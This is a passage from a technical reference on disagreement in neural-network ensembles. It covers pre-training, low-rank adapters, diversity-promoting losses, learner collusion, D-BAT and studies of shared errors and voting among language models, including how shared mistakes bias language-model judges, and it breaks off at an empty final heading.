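Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared these designs in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, using 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each. Their main networks were ResNet-50s pre-trained on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. For each design they fine-tuned 60 candidates and built an ensemble of up to 15, adding at each step the network that most reduced the loss on held-out images. The table shows their average accuracies converted to errors.

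| Model or ensemble | All 19 tasks | Ordinary photographs | Specialist images, such as medical scans | Scene structure, such as counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 29.4% | 22.2% | 16.4% | 42.1% |
| One pre-trained network, different fine-tuning seeds | 25.1% | 21.5% | 14.1% | 33.8% |
| One pre-trained network, different fine-tuning settings | 24.4% | 19.9% | 14.4% | 33.4% |
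| Fifteen separately pre-trained networks to choose from | 23.5% | 18.7% | 13.8% | 32.3% |

Most of the overall improvement did not require separate pre-training. Part of it may come from selecting good candidates on held-out images rather than from combining predictions. Separate pre-training mattered most for ordinary photographs, where changing only the fine-tuning seed lowered the error by less than a point.

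Mustafa and colleagues also built ensembles from 244 "experts", each a general network trained briefly on one slice of the pre-training data. These ensembles reached an error of 23.6%, almost the same as the separately pre-trained networks, so different data can add useful variety even after long shared training. Ensembles of randomly chosen experts did worse than ensembles of experts whose features already suited the task.

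### BERT on GLUE

Pre-training models separately doesn't guarantee a high DER. The 25 BERT language models that Theisen and colleagues checked for competence were each pre-trained from a different random start. After fine-tuning on the seven text-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the DER was below 1 and the EIR was low on every task.

The 25 models had no shared starting point, so that can't explain this result. The DER's convention of pairing each member with itself can't explain it either, because it lowers the ratio by only 4% for 25 members.

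Theisen and colleagues attribute the low DERs to BERT's size. The model is large relative to the GLUE training sets and can easily fit them without error, like the interpolating image classifiers that gained little from voting. The shared pre-training recipe may also be a cause, since all 25 models are reproductions of one original and may have learned the same weaknesses from similar text. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't include an ensemble fine-tuned from a single pre-trained BERT, so it can't show how much lower the DER would have been if the models had started from the same weights.

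### Which randomness matters in light fine-tuning

Ensemble members that share pre-trained weights can differ only in how they are fine-tuned. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three sources of randomness in fine-tuning: the initial weights of the new output layer, the order of the training data, and the subset of the data each model sees. In the main experiments, each subset was a random 10% of the data.

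The researchers estimated accuracy on shifted data without labels. Their method relies on agreement between models following the same line as accuracy when the data change. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true accuracy. For the first column, they trained only an output layer on top of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions. For the other columns, they fine-tuned all the weights of small language models.

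| What differs between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's initial weights | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Models that differed only in the order or subset of their training data made the same new mistakes on shifted data, so they agreed almost as often as on the original data even though their accuracy had dropped. When models had different output layers, agreement fell along with accuracy.

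When only the output layer is trained with the usual losses, runs on the same data approach the same predictions if training continues long enough. The initial weights can therefore matter only because training stops early. The weights then keep some of their random starting values in directions that the training data barely constrain, and those directions may affect predictions on unfamiliar images. The researchers offer no theory of the effect, so this explanation is a conjecture.

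The advantage of new output layers shrank as training changed more of the network. Fine-tuning all of CLIP gave an estimation error of 29% with new output layers, 34% with data subsets and 70% with data order. All three sources of randomness worked for ResNet18 networks trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, and for GPT-2 when it generated its answers as text. In one test that trained only an output layer on GPT-2, data subsets did slightly better than new output layers. The experiments didn't measure ensemble error, so they don't show which source is best for voting.

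### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning by freezing the pre-trained weights and training a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the correction's rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 32,000 trained parameters instead of a million. One of the two thin matrices usually starts at zero, so every ensemble member initially makes the same predictions as the pre-trained model.

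*ST-LoRA* (2026) directly reports pairwise label disagreement for models that label each pixel of agricultural images. Without a learning-rate schedule, the LoRA ensemble disagreed less than an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models. Adding a schedule increased disagreement among the LoRA models and reduced it among the fully fine-tuned ones, which brought the two rates close together. The researchers suspect that full fine-tuning needs higher learning rates to produce comparable diversity. The training recipe may therefore explain part of the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning.

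Two studies seem to find different effects of adapter rank on diversity, but they vary rank differently. *POETS* (2026) used language models that share one base and have separate adapters, and found that raising the rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased the difference between members' output probabilities. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 261 adapted models that predict brain activity, and found that differences in rank, seed, layer choice and training subset added little diversity, while differences in architecture added more. A higher rank gives every member more freedom to depart from the base model, whereas mixing ranks only makes that freedom differ between members. In the brain-activity study, the more diverse models also tended to be weaker individually, with a correlation of 0.74.

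Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied how much training the members of an ensemble share. They trained small language models together at first, then separately with different data orders. The later the models branched, the less their predictions differed, and the decline followed a simple power law. By this account, LoRA ensembles are less diverse because they branch very late. They measured diversity as the drop in log loss from combining the models, which need not match label disagreement exactly.

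### How pre-training changes the disagreement-error ratio

Pre-training usually lowers both disagreement and error, the two parts of the DER. Suppose two networks trained from scratch are each wrong on 30% of inputs and disagree on 27%, a ratio of 0.9. If pre-training halves both numbers, the ratio stays at 0.9, and voting can remove the same share of the errors but only half as many percentage points. If the error halves while disagreement falls by two-thirds, to 9%, the ratio drops to 0.6 and the ensemble gains less from voting. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured a ratio of about 0.6 for networks that shared supervised pre-trained weights.

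Separate pre-training slows the fall in disagreement, but the effect of scale is less clear. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in several families of language models, when size increased tenfold, the part of the avoidable loss that ensembling removes fell by roughly 24% to 37%, and the part that remains fell by 42% to 53%. Ensembling therefore removed a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models.

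This trend does not imply a rising EIR. The next word in a text is often unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues exclude. The EIR is a share of the total test error, including mistakes that no model could avoid. As models improve, the total loss levels off near this unavoidable minimum while the gain from combining models keeps shrinking, so the gain must eventually become a smaller share of the total.

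The best available ensemble can still have a low ratio. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests with 1,000 training images, ensembles of networks trained from scratch did worse than a single fine-tuned network.

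## Experiments: training ensemble members to disagree

In the experiments so far, disagreement varied because something else changed, such as the networks' width or initial weights. Most of those changes also altered the members' errors, so the results do not show whether raising disagreement on purpose would make the ensemble's vote more accurate. A more direct test adds a term to the training loss that rewards members for making different predictions, then compares the result with an ensemble whose members were trained separately.

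### What extra disagreement costs

Two members that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%. Each additional percentage point of disagreement raises their average error by at least half a point. Below 10%, training can raise disagreement by moving shared errors onto different inputs or by adding errors that the members don't share, but only moving shared errors lowers the error of the vote.

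The table shows some possible outcomes for three members choosing between two classes. The first row describes the ensemble before any attempt to diversify it.

| Where the members err | Average member error | Disagreement rate | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss the same 5% of inputs | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| The same, and each also misses a separate 2% alone | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| The same, and each pair also misses a separate 1% | 7% | 2% | 8% |
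| All three miss the same 2%, and each misses a separate 5% alone | 7% | 10% | 2% |

In the second row, the majority outvotes every new error, so the vote is as accurate as before. The ensemble improvement rate (EIR) still rises from 0% to 29%, because the members got worse and the vote did not. In the third row, the new errors coincide in pairs and the vote gets worse. The last row is the only one in which separate errors replace shared ones, and there the vote improves although each member is worse than before.

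Trading member accuracy for diversity therefore lowers ensemble error only when the ensemble's gain over its average member grows by more than the average member's error does. Sadrtdinov and colleagues' cyclic sampling with large steps did not meet this condition, because it raised the gain by 1.8 percentage points and the average member error by 3.5.

### A loss with a diversity term

The disagreement rate can't itself guide training, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves all its labels as they were. Training methods therefore work with the predicted probabilities. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. For squared error this is Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity. The training objective is then

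$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta} = \text{average member loss} - \beta \cdot \text{diversity} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{average member loss} + \beta\cdot\text{ensemble loss}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ each member trains independently. At $\beta = 1$, called joint training, the members train as if they were a single model, minimizing only the ensemble's loss.

Suppose one member gives the correct class a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, an average of 0.399. Their averaged prediction is 70%, which has a loss of 0.357, and the diversity is the difference between the two, 0.042. A second pair, in which both members give 70%, has the same ensemble loss and no diversity. The second pair has the lower objective at $\beta = 0$, and the two pairs tie at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 2$ the first pair has the lower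 objective, 0.314 against 0.357, although both pairs have the same averaged prediction.

Jeffares and colleagues prove that for $\beta > 1$ the objective is unbounded below if the loss is unbounded. Suppose there are two classes and two members, and the probability given to the correct class approaches 1 for one member and 0 for the other. The ensemble's prediction stays near 50% and its loss near 0.69, while the average member loss grows without limit. At $\beta = 2$ the objective therefore falls towards minus infinity, even though the ensemble predicts no better than chance.

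### Small and large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, found that encouraging predictive diversity during training almost always produced worse ensembles. They recommend building ensembles from less diverse but more accurate members. They trace the trade-off between diversity and the performance of individual networks to the Jensen gap, the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. Widening this gap improves the ensemble only if the average loss rises by less than the gap does.

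Whether members can be made to differ without changing their average prediction depends on how confident they are. In regression, two members that both output 4 can move to 3 and 5. Two small classifiers that both give the correct class a probability of 60% can move to 50% and 70%. But a large network that fits its training data often gives the correct class a probability close to 100%. For two such networks to differ by ten points, one must drop to 90% or lower, so their average is at most 95%. A stronger diversity term lowers the average further and, on some inputs, changes the ensemble's label from right to wrong.

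In further large-scale experiments in 2023, the same group found that terms encouraging diversity harmed ensembles of high-capacity classifiers, and that terms discouraging it could help. Small models, by contrast, benefit from methods that create variety, such as bagging, or boosting, where each new model is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

### Diversity that does not carry over to new data

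Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and independent training on ImageNet for eight architectures, in ensembles of three to ten members. Independent training gave a lower error in every case, even though joint training optimises the quantity on which researchers judge an ensemble. Five ResNet-18 networks had an error of 31.9% when trained independently and 37.3% when trained jointly. Across the eight architectures, joint training raised the error by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points.

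Their explanation is "learner collusion", in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. Two regression models that both output 4 have no diversity. If one shifts to 14 and the other to −6, their mean is still 4 and their ambiguity is 100, but neither model has learned anything new about the data. Independent training would penalise these shifts heavily, but they do not change the joint loss.

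Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in small networks trained on four tabular regression problems, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

- Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ and then rose steeply near 1, often far above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Subtracting a constant offset from each member, chosen so that the ensemble's predictions did not change, typically removed about half of the diversity at $\beta = 1$.
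- Deleting a random 20% to 60% of the members at test time did much more damage near $\beta = 1$ than elsewhere, because the remaining members' shifts no longer cancelled.

The steep rise near $\beta = 1$ has an algebraic explanation. For squared error, the objective is equivalent to training each member independently on a target shifted from the true value by $\alpha$ times the ensemble's error, in the opposite direction, where $\beta = 1 - 1/(1+\alpha)^2$. At $\beta = 0.75$ the shift is as large as the ensemble's error. At $\beta = 0.99$ it is nine times as large, so if the ensemble overshoots by 1, each member trains towards a value 9 below the truth.

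Collusion did little harm on one of the four problems, predicting the reach of Facebook posts. Diversity grew enormously there but test error hardly changed, apparently because a single input feature carried almost all the information. The harm was clearer in classification. For ensembles of five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, full joint training gave the lowest test accuracy, the individual members were also poor, and the gap between training and test loss was larger than under independent training. Intermediate values of $\beta$ usually did little damage, so partial joint training may still be useful, although Jeffares and colleagues report that their first attempt to prevent collusion failed.

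### Disagreement on unlabelled data

A diversity term on the training data conflicts directly with the labels there. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, avoid the conflict by asking for disagreement only on unlabelled inputs from a different source. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model normally. A second model then trains on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes and an unlabelled input $x$, the penalty is

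$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ are the probabilities that the two models give class $k$ on $x$. The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels differ if one draws each at random from a model's probabilities, so it is a smooth version of the disagreement rate. If both models give class 0 a probability of 90%, the chance is 18% and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives class 0 only 10%, the chance is 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20. With more classes, the method treats the label predicted by one of the models as the first class and all other labels together as the second.

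The method targets cases where several rules fit the training data equally well. Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. Ordinary networks learned the colours, which are simpler than the shapes, and misclassified 87.7% of the test images. The better of two D-BAT models misclassified 9.8%.

Results on more natural images were mixed. The table gives test errors when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images. The better D-BAT model is the one with higher validation accuracy.

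| Data set | One ordinary model | Better of two D-BAT models | Two ordinary models combined | Two D-BAT models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection across hospitals) | 19.7% | 6.9% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 14.0% | 11.3% | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in several visual styles) | 49.6% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 47.3% |

On Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, the combined D-BAT pair performed worse than the better of its two members. Most of the benefit on these datasets came from producing one good model to select rather than from combining two different models. Selecting that model requires labelled validation data.

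The choice of unlabelled data matters too. The combined pair's error on Camelyon17 was 8.1% when the unlabelled tissue images came from the test hospital, but 14.1% when they came from a different one. In another test, each image joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label only in training. Ordinary models did no better than chance. D-BAT's error was 26.7% when the unlabelled pictures also showed cars and trucks, but 42.0% when they showed other things.

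Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two equally predictive features, that the second model will use the feature the first ignores. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the two features point to different classes. They also warn that the method fails if the unlabelled inputs are too easy to distinguish from ordinary ones, because the second model can then keep the first model's rule on ordinary inputs and give different answers only on the unlabelled ones.

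Even with suitable data, D-BAT slightly reduced accuracy on familiar inputs. On five classes of CIFAR-10, ensembles of four networks had an average error of 8.8% with D-BAT and 8.0% with ordinary training.

### Disagreement on hard training images

Suitable unlabelled data are often unavailable for a large and varied data set such as ImageNet. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) instead apply the D-BAT penalty to the training images, giving more weight to those that are hard for the ensemble. An image's weight is the ensemble's loss on it, divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. Late in training, an image with a loss of 2 in a batch averaging 0.5 gets a weight of 8. Early in training, an image with a loss of 20 in a batch averaging 5 gets a weight of only 0.8, although its loss is also four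 times the batch average. The penalty therefore stays weak until the ensemble is accurate enough for its losses to show which images are hard. To save computation, they apply the penalty to one random pair of members per batch and train only the last two layers of a pre-trained network.

The table compares the errors of ensembles that average their members' outputs. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

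| Ensemble | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, different seeds | 14.6% | 60.1% | 53.7% |
| 5 members, diversified | 14.7% | 57.0% | 51.3% |
| 50 members, different seeds | 14.5% | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| 50 members, different training settings | 14.5% | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| 50 members, diversified | 16.4% | 49.4% | 46.2% |

Five diversified members reduced errors on unusual images while barely increasing them on ordinary ones. Fifty members reduced errors on unusual images further, but increased them more on ordinary ones. The networks with different seeds were an easy baseline to beat because they also had only two trainable layers. Five of them gave an average of only 1.05 different labels per validation image. The disagreement penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that training random pairs of members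 sometimes produced diversity and better results without the penalty.

A very strong disagreement penalty made one ensemble useless as a classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues also used ensembles to detect unfamiliar images, expecting members to differ more on them. Their best detector of corrupted images gave five different labels to practically every image, including ordinary ones, so at least four of its five members were wrong each time. Its accuracy on ImageNet validation images was 1.0%. Its members' probabilities still differed slightly more on corrupted images, so it ranked a heavily corrupted image as more unusual than an ordinary one 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the best ensemble without a disagreement penalty.

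### Tuning for the ensemble without a diversity term

In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) also take the ensemble's performance into account, but without changing any member's loss. They train members independently and choose shared settings by the ensemble's results on held-out data. In tests on image, graph, tabular and text classification, this generally matched or improved on tuning each model alone, though the size of the effect varied widely between tasks.

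Early stopping and temperature scaling gave the clearest benefits. Early stopping ends training once held-out performance stops improving, and temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less confident. Choosing the stopping point for the whole ensemble may let each member train past its own best point. Older theory suggests that such slight overfitting can help by making members more varied. The approach leaves little scope for collusion, since each member still has to fit the labels by itself.

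Temperature scaling never changes which class a member ranks first, so it doesn't change the disagreement rate or the majority vote. It can still change the label the ensemble predicts by averaging probabilities, and it changes how well calibrated those probabilities are. Improvements from joint tuning are therefore not all evidence that disagreement helps.

### When the trade can pay

Training members to disagree is most likely to help when they share many errors that another rule could correct, as with the coloured digits, and least likely to help when they are already accurate and confident on data like their training data. The members must also remain good enough to meet the competence condition, which Rystrøm and colleagues' medical classifiers did not meet at low recall.

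With fifty members on ImageNet, the diversified ensemble's error rate was 1.9 points higher on ordinary images and 11.8 points lower on ImageNet-A than that of an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds. By a rough estimate, the diversified ensemble would make fewer errors overall if more than about 14% of the images in use resembled ImageNet-A. The threshold is about 19% when the diversified ensemble is compared with fifty members with varied training settings, which did no worse than the seed-only ensemble on ordinary images. For images like those in ImageNet-R, the two thresholds are about 19% and 26%.

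## Surveys of model pools: disagreement among models built differently

The ensembles discussed so far mostly combined models with the same architecture and similar error rates. People also combine available models that may differ in architecture, training method, developer and accuracy. To study such mixtures, researchers collect a pool of trained models, form many ensembles from it and check whether the more diverse ensembles have lower test error. In these surveys, disagreement has usually been a poor predictor of ensemble error, largely because weaker models disagree more.

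### Ten diversity measures and a weak link to accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker's classic comparison covers ten diversity measures. Four are averages over pairs of members: correctness disagreement, double fault, error correlation and the Q-statistic. The other six describe the whole ensemble. One of them, "difficulty", is the variance across inputs of the share of members that are right, and it is high when the members fail on the same inputs. Some of the ten are nearly equivalent. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance of an ensemble of $L$ members is always $(L-1)/(2L)$ times its correctness disagreement, and with three members the entropy of the votes is also a multiple of that disagreement.

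Kuncheva and Whitaker began with artificial records of right and wrong answers. Each ensemble had three, five or nine members, all about 60% accurate or all about 70% accurate. Every pair within an ensemble was about equally dependent, and the degree of dependence varied between ensembles. Kuncheva and Whitaker then compared each of the ten diversity measures with the ensemble's gain over its best member, using rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Every correlation was at least 0.94 in absolute value.

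The link between disagreement and the accuracy of the vote weakened when some pairs could be more dependent than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker kept each classifier's accuracy at 60% and listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. The rank correlation fell to 0.52. In one of these ensembles, the pairs disagree on 8, 18 and 20 inputs, an average of 51%, compared with the 48% expected from independent classifiers of this accuracy. Yet the vote is right on only 17 inputs, one fewer than each member, because two members are both wrong on eight inputs that the third gets right.

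For real data, Kuncheva and Whitaker used measurements of 569 breast tumours, each benign or malignant. They divided ten features among three simple classifiers in thousands of ways, which produced 14,700 ensembles whose members varied in both accuracy and dependence. Disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the gain of the majority vote over the best member, and no measure exceeded 0.38. Double fault had a correlation of 0.18 in the wrong direction, meaning that ensembles whose members shared more errors gained slightly more. Kuncheva and Whitaker judged that the measures had no useful predictive value here, but added that the gains were small, which may have made them hard to predict.

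They found the same weakness in nine-member ensembles on two other data sets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points. The correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the data and the training method. Double fault was an exception, reaching a correlation of −0.95 for bagged neural networks on the speech sounds. Shipp and Kuncheva also compared ten measures on two data sets and found that only double fault and difficulty correlated reasonably well with majority-vote accuracy. They had expected this, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. Double fault falls when members become more accurate or more varied, so its correlation with vote accuracy partly reflects how accurate the members are.

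### Image models trained in increasingly different ways

One way to separate variety from accuracy is to compare only models that are about equally accurate. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 image classifiers and kept mainly to those with an accuracy between 74% and 78% on ImageNet. They paired each with the same ResNet-50 and graded the pairs by how differently the two models had learned:

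- the same recipe with a new random start;
- different training settings, such as the learning rate;
- a different architecture;
- a different training objective on the same images;
- a different, much larger training set.

Correctness disagreement rose along this list, and so did the accuracy of the pair's combined prediction. The most different partner was ALIGN, a network that learned by matching images to their captions and classified ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, and together they reached 83.4%. The pair made about 31% fewer errors than its members did on average.

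A majority vote of two members can't beat the better one, so these gains depend on confidence. When the models differ, the more confident one usually decides the combined label. Let $I$ be the correctness disagreement and $c$ the share of those inputs on which the combination is right. The average member is right on half of them, so the combination gains

$$\left(c - \tfrac12\right) I$$

over the average member, plus any inputs that it gets right although both members are wrong. If $I$ is 20%, the gain is 2 points when $c$ is 60% and 6 points when $c$ is 80%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that both quantities increased as the training methods diverged, so disagreement became more frequent and also more useful.

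Specialisation accounts for the second effect. Two ResNet-50s with different random starts were about equally confident on the images that only one of them got right. CLIP, another network trained on captions, was much more confident than the ResNet-50 on images that only CLIP got right, and much less confident on images that only the ResNet-50 got right. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on natural ones.

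Variety could make even a much weaker model useful. Adding a small CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy to the ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%, 8 points above the two models' average. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also started from a model with 82.9% accuracy and repeatedly added whichever weaker model helped the ensemble most. The ensemble reached 86.7%, although none of the added models exceeded 77.4%. Earlier work had suggested that accurate models rarely miss what weaker ones get right, but the models in that work had mostly been trained on the same images with similar objectives.

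### Shared wrong answers among language models

Language models come from many companies, which may make them differ from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the two mentioned earlier) tests how much they do. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University.

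For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and calculated the share on which the two chose the same wrong answer. For models A and B in the worked example at the start of this reference, that share is 4 out of 6, or 67%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if models had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33.3% at random. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

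Agreement on wrong answers matters in plurality voting because a correct minority can win only if the wrong votes are split. Shared wrong answers also bring two models' disagreement rate closer to their correctness disagreement, the rate at which exactly one of them is correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs matched most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture was associated with a match rate 7.6 percentage points higher, and sharing a company with one 6.6 points higher. Accuracy mattered most on Helm. There, the expected match rate for two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy, about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate, and about 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate.

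The regression doesn't show why accurate models share more wrong answers. A weak model may often be guessing, which would scatter its wrong answers. An accurate model misses fewer questions, and a larger share of those may have a wrong option that every model tends to choose, or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, these make up 30% of the apparent errors of a model with a 10% error rate, but at most 7.5% of the errors of one with a 40% error rate. Models may also be converging internally. Kim, Garg and colleagues point to work in which researchers could translate one model's internal representations into another's.

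Any measure of shared errors therefore depends on how strongly wrong options attract models in general. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using the other models in the pool to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. They then count only the agreement beyond that level.

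### Similarity adjusted for chance

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for this. It builds on error consistency, a kappa statistic computed from records of right and wrong answers. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probabilities the models assign to all the answer options, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one.

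Labels alone are enough to show the effect of such an adjustment. Models A and B choose the same label on 84 of 100 inputs. If they were independent, with the same accuracies and with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would agree on about 76. The adjusted similarity is the excess agreement over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (84 − 76)/(100 − 76), or about 0.34 when calculated from unrounded values. As with kappa, weaker models with the same disagreement rate would score higher, because they would agree less often by chance.

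Goel and colleagues found that more capable models still make more similar mistakes after this adjustment, in agreement with Kim, Garg and colleagues. The two results aren't fully independent, because both studies used answers published for Hugging Face's leaderboard.

Shared mistakes also distort the other use of disagreement, estimating a model's error without labels. Many developers use a strong language model as a judge and mark another model's answer as wrong when it differs from the judge's. The measured error is then the disagreement rate between the two models. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of questions and a weaker model on 30%, and that both are wrong on 9%, with the same wrong answer on 6%. They disagree on 10 + 30 − 9 − 6 = 25% of questions, so the weaker model looks better than it is. Now suppose a stronger model is wrong on 5%, and that both it and the judge are wrong on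 4.5%, with the same wrong answer on 4%. They disagree on 6.5%, so the stronger model looks worse than it is. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern for every judge they examined on Helm, and accuracy was often inflated more for models from the judge's own company.

Disagreement among models does not reveal errors that they all share. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models imitate survey respondents from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. Errors common to all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement separated bad estimates from good ones only moderately. The models disagreed more on a bad estimate than on a good one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to 87% when the estimate was a difference between two countries, because much of the shared error was the same in both countries and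 cancelled.

### An audit of votes among language models

Donghwan Kim's 2026 study tests whether diversity measures predict how much an ensemble's vote improves on its best member. It uses three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects in multiple-choice form, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and MuSiQue asks for short written answers that draw on several documents. Kim evaluated every possible ensemble of two, three and four models, counting a vote as correct when more than half the members were correct. On MuSiQue this score is only a diagnostic, because correct answers worded differently would not automatically count as the same vote.

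The table gives the results for three members. "Disagreement" means correctness disagreement, averaged over pairs. The adjusted correlations remove the effect of the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Three-member ensembles | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Votes that beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
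| Mean gain over the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Disagreement and gain, raw correlation | −0.690 | −0.621 | −0.585 |
| Disagreement and gain, adjusted | +0.290 | +0.246 | −0.130 |
| Double fault and gain, raw correlation | −0.482 | −0.299 | −0.182 |
| Double fault and gain, adjusted | −0.398 | −0.515 | −0.175 |

Every ensemble had some potential for improvement, because at least one member was right on some question that the best member missed. A three-member vote corrects the best member only when both of the other members are right, which Kim calls a rescue. It does harm when the best member is right and both of the others are wrong. Harm was 2.7 times as common as rescue on MMLU-Pro, 3.3 times on TruthfulQA and 3.9 times on MuSiQue. The gain is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so the average MMLU-Pro vote lost accuracy, rescuing the best member on about 2% of questions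 and wrongly overruling it on about 6%. No four-member vote beat its best member on any of the three sets, with ties counted as wrong.

The best member is hard to beat partly because Kim identified it on the same questions used to score the vote. In practice, a user has to choose a member beforehand and may choose wrongly. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, three-member votes beat it more often, but still in only 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of cases.

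Ensembles whose members disagreed more gained less on all three sets. Gain also tended to be higher when errors overlapped more, with a correlation of about +0.5 between gain and the share of a pair's combined errors that both members make. The members' accuracy explains most of this. On MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, disagreement had a correlation of about −0.92 with the members' mean accuracy, so ensembles with high disagreement nearly always consisted of weak models.

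To adjust for accuracy, Kim ranked the ensembles on each quantity, removed what the best and mean accuracies predicted, and correlated the remainders. Disagreement then correlated positively with gain on the two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA. The evidence is modest, because when Kim repeated the analysis on random subsets of the models, the interval for the correlation clearly excluded zero only on MMLU-Pro. The interval just touched zero on TruthfulQA. On MuSiQue the correlation was negative but not clearly different from zero.

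The adjusted correlations for double fault mostly reflect the same fact as those for disagreement, so they add little separate support. Once mean accuracy is fixed, the error identity means that each extra point of double fault lowers disagreement by exactly two points. The two adjusted correlations differ in size because ranking the data makes this relation less exact. The three-member formula also builds in a negative effect of double fault on gain, so the sign of the correlation was partly predictable. Its strength depended on the adjustment, and it shrank to −0.284, −0.204 and −0.065 when Kim removed the effect of all three members' accuracies.

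Kim also tried to predict gains on new questions. The best and mean member accuracies, measured on half of the questions, explained 54%, 39% and 59% of the variation in gain on the other half for the three sets. Adding disagreement raised these figures by 2.4, 5.5 and 0.9 percentage points. But when the prediction used all three members' accuracies, adding disagreement made the prediction slightly worse on every set. For someone choosing among these models, a labelled test of each candidate's accuracy would have been much more useful than a measure of diversity.

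Kim kept only the questions for which every model gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the rest, which could shift the exact numbers. The models also differed between the three sets, but using only the 19 models common to all three gave almost the same shares of winning votes (10.0%, 4.3% and 0.7%).

### Why the correlation changes sign

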